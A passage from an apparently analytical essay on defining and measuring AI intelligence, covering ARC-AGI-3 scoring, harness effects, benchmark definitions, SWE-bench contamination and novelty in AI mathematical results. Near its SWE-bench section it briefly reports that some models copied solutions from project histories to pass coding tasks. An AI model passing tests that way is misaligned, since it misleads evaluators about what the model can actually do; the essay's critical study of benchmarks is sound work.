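At $3,460 for a small puzzle, o3 was clearly inefficient. But a cheaper run scored 75.7% for about $20 a task, so spending 172 times as much added only 12 percentage points. Blind search also fails quickly as rules get longer. Ten operations in a row would allow almost 100 quadrillion combinations, so a system would need a good idea of where to look. Knowing where to look is part of what people mean by intelligence, so search and intelligence aren't as separate as the argument requires.

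Pfister and Jud propose that an agent is more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. Their definition is close to Chollet's, but they don't say how to measure diversity or how to weigh these factors against each other. If one agent can reach five goals in each of two worlds, and another can reach two goals in each of five, the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

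They also disagree with Chollet about scope. He wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, using the core knowledge that people are born with. They would rather test an agent in worlds it knows nothing about, perhaps a simulated Mars where it has to build housing for astronauts, or a gas planet with four dimensions of space. Each agent would get only one attempt at each world. Core knowledge would not help in the stranger worlds and might be a handicap. But without human results, it would be hard to tell whether a low score meant that the agent was unintelligent or that the world was nearly impossible.

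### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a third version in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the static puzzles with games, so trying something out now counts against the player. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

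In one game, which resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out which shapes are dangerous and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether a program that solved two of the games could be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

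The foundation tested each candidate game on ten members of the public who had never seen it, and considered the game only if at least two completed every level. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by the number of actions they took and uses the upper median as the human baseline (the third-best result when four or five people finish). People who gave up don't affect the baseline for levels they never reached. A human score of 100% therefore represents a fairly good player on the harder levels, and many people would score lower.

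### Counting moves

The score for a level compares the human baseline with the agent's number of actions:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, its efficiency is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, and its score is 0.5² = 0.25. Without the square, the agent would score 0.5, which the foundation considered too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person. An agent that takes five times as many would score 0.04, and the foundation stops official runs at that point to save money.

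Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes 40 actions against a baseline of 20 on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15 = 46.7%

Two caps also limit the score. The first lets an agent that beats the baseline earn at most 115% on a level, so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the result. (The paper's formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.) The second limits the score for a game to the completed levels' share of the total weight. An agent with 115% on each of the first four levels and nothing on the fifth would have a weighted average of 76.7%, but this cap reduces its score to 10 ÷ 15 = 66.7%. The final score is the average over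 all the games.

This calculation is much simpler than Chollet's formula. Actions stand in for experience, and the design of the games is supposed to keep priors and difficulty about the same for everyone. The calculation also captures some of the efficiency that the formula leaves out, because an agent needs actions both to discover how a level works and to carry out its plan. An agent that explores for 30 actions and then wins in 10 gets the same score as one that understands the level after 10 actions and then takes a clumsy route of 30.

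### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model scored half a percent. By November, one had reached 100%, though under different conditions.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| **September** | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| **November** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| **November** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

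The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the Claude score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize on GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

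In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize also looked at the notes the model kept while playing and found that it had made up a compact shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Because the model came up with the shorthand itself, it is at least a small invention in the sense of the two-part account.

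Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that machines would still need many more actions than people even on the games they could solve. This was true of brute-force methods, but once a leading model understood a game, it usually needed only about as many actions as a person. The leading models' scores may therefore mostly reflect which levels they can solve, and the efficiency formula may matter less than its designers expected.

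### Other resources

The foundation knew that actions are only one of the resources a system uses. It chose to count them partly because people and machines can both be scored on them. Fewer actions also tend to mean less data and less risk, and counting them penalises a system that tries everything until something works.

However, the score doesn't count thinking. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The model was about twice as efficient as they were in actions, but 27 times as expensive. ARC Prize estimates that the human cost would be less than a tenth of a cent if we counted only the energy a person's brain uses, at the price of electricity. As with the two couriers, the ranking depends on which resource we count. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost,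 which is probably better than combining them into one number.

Because thinking doesn't count toward the score, the games also don't entirely rule out massive trial and error. Zeng and colleagues built a system called Schema that has a model write down the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and then use it to plan. The model can test any number of plans this way without taking an action in the game. But it first has to discover the rules from a limited number of real moves, which is much of what Pfister and Jud thought ARC failed to test.

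### What the model remembers

Schema and the adapted setup are both harnesses, meaning software around a model that controls its input, memory and tools. A harness can contain a lot of human knowledge. The foundation reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. To show that a high score on the public games can mean little, the foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

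For this reason, Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% as very different results. OpenAI had already made the case for the adapted setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard setup at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it became too long. By keeping the reasoning and compressing the history, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

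OpenAI's argument is stronger on the question of human knowledge. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize still thinks a truly general system should succeed in the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, and it now reports both results. The 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore shouldn't be compared with the 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. In the standard setup, Claude led by almost nine points.

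The objection applies better to systems built for the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that uses a model with public weights and scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test their guesses in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices in design and training, not to any single one. In Chollet's terms, some of those choices are priors that the designer supplied, and the system gets credit for them in its score.

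### How long does a game stay new?

The games are also less novel to a model that has practised on similar ones. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model generate ARC-like puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. Most of the real puzzles will then be similar to at least one practice puzzle. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given only grids of numbers and instructions that didn't mention ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour code.

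The foundation published only 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 private, and it made the private ones harder and deliberately different. Training on copies of the public games should therefore help less than it did before. It may still help, since a model could pick up general habits such as trying each control once and watching what moves. Those habits would be useful in many unfamiliar situations, so a model that has them isn't obviously cheating. Chollet's formula would account for them by assigning the model higher priors and the games lower difficulty. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't include this adjustment, and outsiders can't make it without knowing what was in the training data.

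ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as a general intelligence, because the games are small, predictable worlds with fixed goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, but thought the key question was how robust that ability is outside the games.

More games of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the researcher Samuel Albanie declared the benchmark dead, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Because of the caps, a model could now halve its actions again without raising its score. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests might measure open-ended innovation.

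## How do benchmark-based definitions work, and what do they leave out?

ARC Prize did not conclude from GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score that the model was a general intelligence. A benchmark-based definition would require that conclusion because it equates intelligence with the score.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a detailed definition of roughly this kind in *A Definition of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They define it as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and list what such an adult can do. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy of human abilities.

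### From a list of abilities to a percentage

The list adapts the hierarchy's broad abilities into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. Each area contains narrower abilities worth a few percentage points, with example tasks. An evaluator tests a system on the tasks, judges which abilities it has, and adds up the points. A system that reaches 100% counts as an AGI.

On-the-spot reasoning, for example, means solving problems that habit and learned routines can't solve alone. Its 10 points are divided into 2 for deduction, 4 for finding the rule behind a pattern, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The example task for adaptation is a card-sorting test in which the player must infer the sorting rule from simple feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points, missing 2 of the 4 for finding the rule behind a pattern and the 1 for adaptation.

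| Area | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| **Reading and writing** | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| **Mathematics** | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| **On-the-spot reasoning** | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities | 0% | 7% |
| **Working memory** | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
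| **Storing long-term memories** | Recall what the user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| **Retrieving long-term memories** | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| **Visual processing** | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| **Auditory processing** | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| **Speed** | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

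These results are from October 2025, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in every area, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But different weights can change the totals. If the first three areas counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten areas because a single total can hide a serious gap.

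The definition also depends on how a system does a task. A developer can make up for a model's poor long-term memory by including all earlier conversations in its input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and don't accept it as a substitute for long-term memory, because it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up over weeks. Under the two-part account, the system would get credit for reaching the goal but lose some for the extra computation. The contortion might hardly matter for a short task, but over several weeks it could make the system very inefficient.

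### An index with changing contents

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines existing benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The November 2026 version groups nine evaluations into four categories, and each category counts for 25% of the score. The knowledge-work category includes business projects with thousands of source files, and the coding category includes changes to open-source software. The science category covers physics problems and scientific work at a computer terminal. The general category tests models on difficult questions and factual knowledge, with separate credit for not making up answers.

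Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, calculates that the model Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. These average about 26, which matches the model's official score, although Raschka's category scores don't always reproduce the official number exactly.

Artificial Analysis calls the index a helpful synthesis with limitations, so the company isn't claiming that the score captures all of intelligence. Using the index as a definition would have odd results, because its contents keep changing. In September 2026, the company added harder tests and dropped some easier ones. The table compares scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in July, and one it published on 1 September, with the version 4.3 scores from later that month.

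| Model | Earlier score | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 66 (September) | 53 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 61 (July) | 51 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 60 (July) | 50 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 59 (July) | 47 |

Claude Fable 5.1's index score fell by a fifth within a month. Under a strict benchmark-based definition, the model therefore lost a fifth of its intelligence. The drop is more naturally explained by the test getting harder, but this assumes that the model has some ability apart from its score, which a strict benchmark-based definition rules out. The ranking of these four models stayed the same, so the index seems more reliable for comparing models on one version than for measuring any model's intelligence in absolute terms.

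### Fixed tasks, unpriced and undated

A benchmark-based definition fixes the tasks in advance for everyone, whereas the two-part account sorts goals into familiar and novel separately for each agent. The benchmark-based definition also usually leaves out the resources needed to succeed. Under it, a system gets the same credit whether it worked out a method or had practised it thousands of times.

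Systems with the same score can differ in cost. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. The company publishes these costs beside the index but doesn't include them in it. Under the two-part account, if efficiency is measured in money, Astra would be more than twice as efficient on whichever of the tasks were familiar to both models.

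The speed area in Hendrycks and colleagues' list comes closest to measuring efficiency, but it covers simple tasks such as reading, copying and reacting to a signal. It doesn't measure how much time, energy or money a system uses on a long, practised job, so two AI accountants could get the same total score even if one prepares a tax return in a minute and the other takes a day.

On-the-spot reasoning comes closest to testing novel goals. Its tasks are supposed to be new to the test-taker, but evaluators can score a system without checking what it saw in training. The card-sorting test is a real puzzle for a person who has never seen it, but it may be closer to a familiar goal for a model that has trained on many descriptions of the test and its usual rules.

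Tests with private tasks or answers made up 45% of version 4.3 of the index. Secrecy makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but the model can still practise on thousands of spreadsheets much like the ones in the test. Although that practice may make the model very useful at work, it also makes a good score weaker evidence of invention.

If a benchmark's questions are public, a lookup table like Block's machine could get full marks. HLE-Diamond, one of the evaluations in the current index, has 1,000 public questions, so a program that stored the answers would earn all 10 points the evaluation contributes. Even people who like benchmarks wouldn't call that program intelligent, so they must be assuming something about how a system got its score.

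### What a list of tests gets right

Still, people can check a test score. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and scoring rules, runs every model under the same conditions, and repeats several evaluations three or five times. Someone who thinks coding is given too much weight can recalculate the total from the separate results. By contrast, nobody can calculate universal intelligence or Chollet's measure exactly, so two people who disagree about a model's score on either have no direct way to settle it.

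A detailed list can also reveal a gap that a general definition would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Unlike the label "fairly intelligent", this result gives researchers a specific weakness to work on, which is a sign of what Carnap called fruitfulness.

Anyone who defines intelligence without reference to benchmarks still needs tests to apply the definition. Chollet wrote a formula for learning efficiency and then built a benchmark. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as achieving novel goals, but they too need standard tasks with right and wrong answers. A supporter of the two-part account would have to choose some familiar goals, some novel ones, a resource for measuring efficiency and a way to score new methods. The result would be a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which is a benchmark. The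 dispute is therefore over how to choose and score the tasks.

When a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Keeping them secret reduces this risk, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from real reports of bugs and missing features in 12 open-source projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, 93 software developers helped select the problems, and three people reviewed each one. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

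OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. One is that many of its tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

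Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems contained errors.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which means that test problems or close copies are in a model's training data. The projects are public and widely discussed, so their code and past fixes easily end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of a problem's description and fix, including the exact line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code.

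Contamination makes the faulty tests more misleading. A model that has memorized the original fix may use the function name that the tests require, while a model that devises its own fix has to guess the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting called "edit_only", which the tests required but the description didn't clearly specify. The problem was novel to a programmer reading the report for the first time, but at least partly familiar to GPT-5.2, so the model's success is weak evidence that it could have invented the fix. The examples show that contamination happened, but not how much it raised any model's score.

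A model that passes a benchmark's tests fairly may still not have done good work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench reviewed code changes by AI models and would have rejected many that passed the tests. Maintainers care about more than whether a program runs, since they have to work with the code afterwards.

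OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If the estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because only 70% were sound. Some of those passes were probably undeserved, because one common fault was a test that accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

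A benchmark without faults or leaks can also stop being useful if models improve until most of them score near the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI evaluations in general as outpaced by the progress they were built to measure. Artificial Analysis removed a set of school competition problems from its index in August 2025, a broad knowledge test in January 2026 and the original version of Humanity's Last Exam that October.

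Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions so that their definition will last. Evaluators can use the best tests available and check for contamination by rephrasing a question or writing a similar one. A good score on a dataset is evidence that a system has an ability, but an evaluator can still decide that it doesn't. This makes the definition more durable than an ordinary benchmark but less repeatable, because two evaluators may choose different questions and award different percentages.

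### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence. They want evaluators to measure generality, which is how well a model does on average across a wide range of tasks:

generality of M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q describes how likely each task is to come up. The definition doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks always being representative, or on a hidden property called intelligence producing the results.

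One illustration of the difference uses robots that have to play handball, badminton and polo. Suppose one engineer designs a robot for all three sports, and it scores 0.7 at each. Another engineer designs a robot only for handball and badminton, and it scores 0.9 at those two but 0.1 at polo. On a fixed test of handball and badminton, the second robot leads 0.9 to 0.7. Over all three sports, the first robot has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.63.

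A third engineer looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind every sport. Dhar and colleagues argue that no single quantity could capture the sports' conflicting demands, and that we don't need one if overlapping demands can explain why some models do well at many tasks. Thomson made a similar argument about g in 1916. This reasoning shows that a common cause is unnecessary, but not that none exists.

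Their evidence against intelligence tests is that models' results on the first two versions of ARC don't match their results on LMArena, where people choose which of two answers they prefer. The mismatch suggests that the two tests measure different things, but it doesn't show that ARC is at fault. People may prefer an answer for its tone, which has little to do with solving an unfamiliar puzzle.

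Dhar and colleagues also point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. They therefore propose a second measure of generality, which is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty. This measure can rate a weaker model as more general. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4, the formula gives the first a generality of 1.22 and the second 0.43, because the first model's successes lie within a narrower range. The measure makes sense only alongside another that records how hard a task a model can manage.

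The bigger difficulty is choosing Q, which means deciding which tasks count and how often each should come up, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose their ten areas and weights. Dhar and colleagues argue that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error of an estimate by a factor of about √n, so an estimate from 100 tasks would be about ten times as precise as an estimate from one. That holds if the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, but benchmark builders usually choose tasks that are convenient to collect and grade.

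Generality also leaves out both efficiency on familiar goals and invention on novel ones. A model's average score doesn't reflect how much the model costs to run or whether it was trained on the tasks beforehand. Prior training may not matter much to a company that wants to know whether a model will do its work, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how the model will handle a task that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

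### Adaptability instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also reject generality. They argue that people only seem general because we don't notice the many things we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can play far better. They conclude that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is "not consistent", because it calls an AI general for matching humans, who aren't general themselves.

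Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk hold that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They are probably right, but their objection is mostly to the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they mean human-level ability, and they could keep their whole list under another name.

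The more important objection to defining intelligence by a list of skills is that the number of possible skills has no practical limit, so evaluators who test them one by one will never finish. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The researchers would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

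They expect the best systems to specialise. Because energy and computing power are limited, a system that learns only to predict protein structures should do it better than one that must also learn to fold laundry. The benchmark total would favour a single broad system even if a set of specialists could do the same work better.

This proposal is close to Chollet's, as its proponents acknowledge, and it differs from the two-part account in the same way. Learning speed is a weak indicator of how efficiently a system uses a skill it has already mastered, and a system can learn quickly without being inventive.

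Goldfeder and colleagues object to tying benchmarks to human performance, but their own definition includes exceeding humans. They also don't specify what makes a task useful. Measuring how fast a system learns avoids testing every skill, but an evaluator still has to choose which skills to test and make sure the system hasn't already learned them.

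## What counts as a novel goal, and how could invention be scored?

A task may be new to the system that attempts it, to the people who built or taught the system, or to everyone. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished the first and last of these cases in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that there is no largest prime number has a psychologically creative idea, although Euclid proved it about 2,300 years ago.

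The two-part account defines novelty relative to the agent, which suits a claim about what an agent can do. The girl had to do the same thinking whether or not Euclid had done it before her. Historical novelty can also be very easy to achieve. Multiplying two random 40-digit numbers is routine, but the result is almost certainly new to the world.

A goal could also count as novel if the system's builders did not foresee it. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, want such systems to handle unforeseen tasks. This standard excludes Block's conversation machine, whose programmers stored every reply in advance. But it would count most sums typed into a calculator as novel, because the designers did not foresee those particular sums, even though they supplied the method for solving them. What the builders foresaw is therefore useful evidence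 of what the system already had, but it doesn't define novelty.

Historical novelty is evidence of the same kind, because an agent can't copy a solution that nobody has found. But checking that nobody has found one takes care. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As Live in the Future (2026) recounts, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, replied within days that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

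### How far from the usual round?

Novelty is a matter of degree. A student might meet an old exercise with new numbers, a familiar method in an unfamiliar subject, or a problem that needs two methods nobody has taught together. Chollet's generalization difficulty is one attempt to measure how far a new task is from familiar ones, but nobody can calculate it exactly. Bieger and colleagues suggest the simpler method of choosing some measurable properties, listing their values for each task, and calculating the distance between the lists.

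The result depends heavily on the properties we choose. Here are three of the courier's jobs:

| | Weight (kg) | Distance (km) | Live animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual parcel** | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Parcel for another town** | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| **Beehive for the houseboat** | 22 | 5 | 20,000 |

If we add up the differences in weight and distance, the parcel for another town is 34 units from the usual one and the beehive only 3, so the beehive looks like the more routine job. If we also count live animals, the 20,000 bees put the beehive 20,003 units away, but counting them as one hive reduces that to 4. The calculation is useful only if we already know which properties affect whether the courier's usual method will work.

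This is especially hard to judge when the system is a language model trained on much of the written record. The closest match in its training data may be in another language or another branch of science, under another name. Developers rarely publish that data, and even if they did, a text search would find matching words more easily than matching ideas.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen encountered this difficulty with a theorem about players who use quantum devices to play many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance of winning all n copies falls at a polynomial rate, as 1/n does, but left open whether it falls exponentially, as 1/2ⁿ does. An OpenAI model later proved that it does fall exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and gets further by using techniques that specialists in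 other fields probably know collectively. The theorem and the use of these techniques on this problem were new, but the techniques themselves may well have been in the model's training data.

The proof still took more than looking up known techniques. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress. If both models were trained on roughly the same literature, access to the techniques wasn't enough, and the successful model had to connect them to the problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because the successful model may also have used far more computing power.

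### Is invention more than reasoning?

Under the two-part account, any method that is new to the agent counts as an invention. A stricter definition would reserve the word for adding a concept or tool that the problem didn't mention, and would treat deriving a method from what one already knows as reasoning.

An old puzzle illustrates the difference. Two opposite corners are cut off a plain board of 8 × 8 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62? There are 12,988,816 ways to cover the full board, so someone who tries arrangements on the cut board one by one may take a very long time. Someone else paints the squares black and white like a chessboard. Opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board.

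A square's colour only records whether its row number plus its column number is even or odd, so anyone who can add could have derived it, although the paint seems to be an invention in the strict sense because the puzzle never mentioned colour. The same is true throughout formal mathematics, where a definition is an abbreviation. We could replace every new term in a proof with what it stands for, and the proof would still work, though it might become too long to read. A new concept therefore makes a solution much easier to find and check, but it adds nothing that reasoning couldn't reach in principle.

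Whether a goal is novel also depends on the agent. A student who trains for mathematics competitions has seen many colouring arguments and will try one at once.

In science the line may be firmer. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days. Abduction proposes an explanation, such as a burst pipe when the street is wet under a clear sky. Zahavy argues that Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because there was too little data, or by deduction, because he would have needed the theory's axioms to start from. Given the axioms, a language model could perhaps have derived their consequences, but Zahavy considers it "structurally incapable" of coming up with the axioms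 themselves.

Zahavy's claim, made in January 2026, is a strong one about what models can never do. The mathematical results later that year weaken the general idea that models can only follow rules they are given, but they don't refute his claim about physics. In mathematics, the axioms usually stay the same, and a model can check whether a proof is correct. A physicist has to choose new axioms when several sets may fit the few observations available.

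An informal proposal describes intelligence as relentless, creative resourcefulness. It was meant to explain how Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" works, but one critic replied that the older phrase already covered this. The critic argued that looking for the best solution makes an agent relentless, ignoring the usual boundaries between fields makes it resourceful, and creativity just results from searching a large enough space for long enough.

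Some AI mathematics looks like long search. Anthropic describes how a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When it was asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which together ran 2,400 commands. The two sessions produced a new lower bound, a smaller result than a proof of the hypothesis.

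But 650 attempts is a tiny number compared with the space of possible ideas, so blind search can't explain the success, just as it can't explain o3's results on the ARC puzzles. The critic can rightly reply that a search may be selective, but then "search" covers almost any process that ends in a solution. Calling the process search doesn't explain why one agent succeeds after hundreds of attempts where another would fail after millions, and a measure of invention should capture that difference.

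### Old questions, new methods

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results that test the two-part account well, because the questions were old and the methods new. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how waves focus. Roughly, the conjecture is that the most extreme focusing must be brief, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than it could be at worst. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that it depends on a new auxiliary differential equation, the sort of added tool that the strict sense of invention requires. The model produced the proof on October 18, and a day later there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

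The other result concerns 3-SAT, which is like the problem of a party host who has a list of conditions, each naming three guests, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl", and wants to know whether any guest list meets them all. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, which is more than a billion for 30 guests. Better algorithms had reduced the exponent to a fixed fraction of n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which is that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, because every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

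OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exponent of the new algorithm as at most a constant times:

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

The part after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can hold. It shrinks extremely slowly. If we set the constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent still equals n for 2¹⁶ guests (4 ÷ √16 = 1). It falls to half of n for 2²⁵⁶ guests (8 ÷ √256 = 0.5), which is about one guest per thousand atoms in the observable universe.

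Anthropic's model reached the same result on the same day as OpenAI's. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. If one model had finished a week earlier, only that one would have been historically creative in Boden's sense, even though the other's work would have been no different.

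As with the beehive, the two-part account could treat these results as efficiency or invention, depending on how the goal is described. Mathematicians had pursued the local smoothing conjecture for 35 years, so the question was familiar, but the models had no practised method that answered it, which makes the goal novel by the account's definition. A sceptic could instead describe the goal as "prove a theorem", which is familiar because developers train models to do it.

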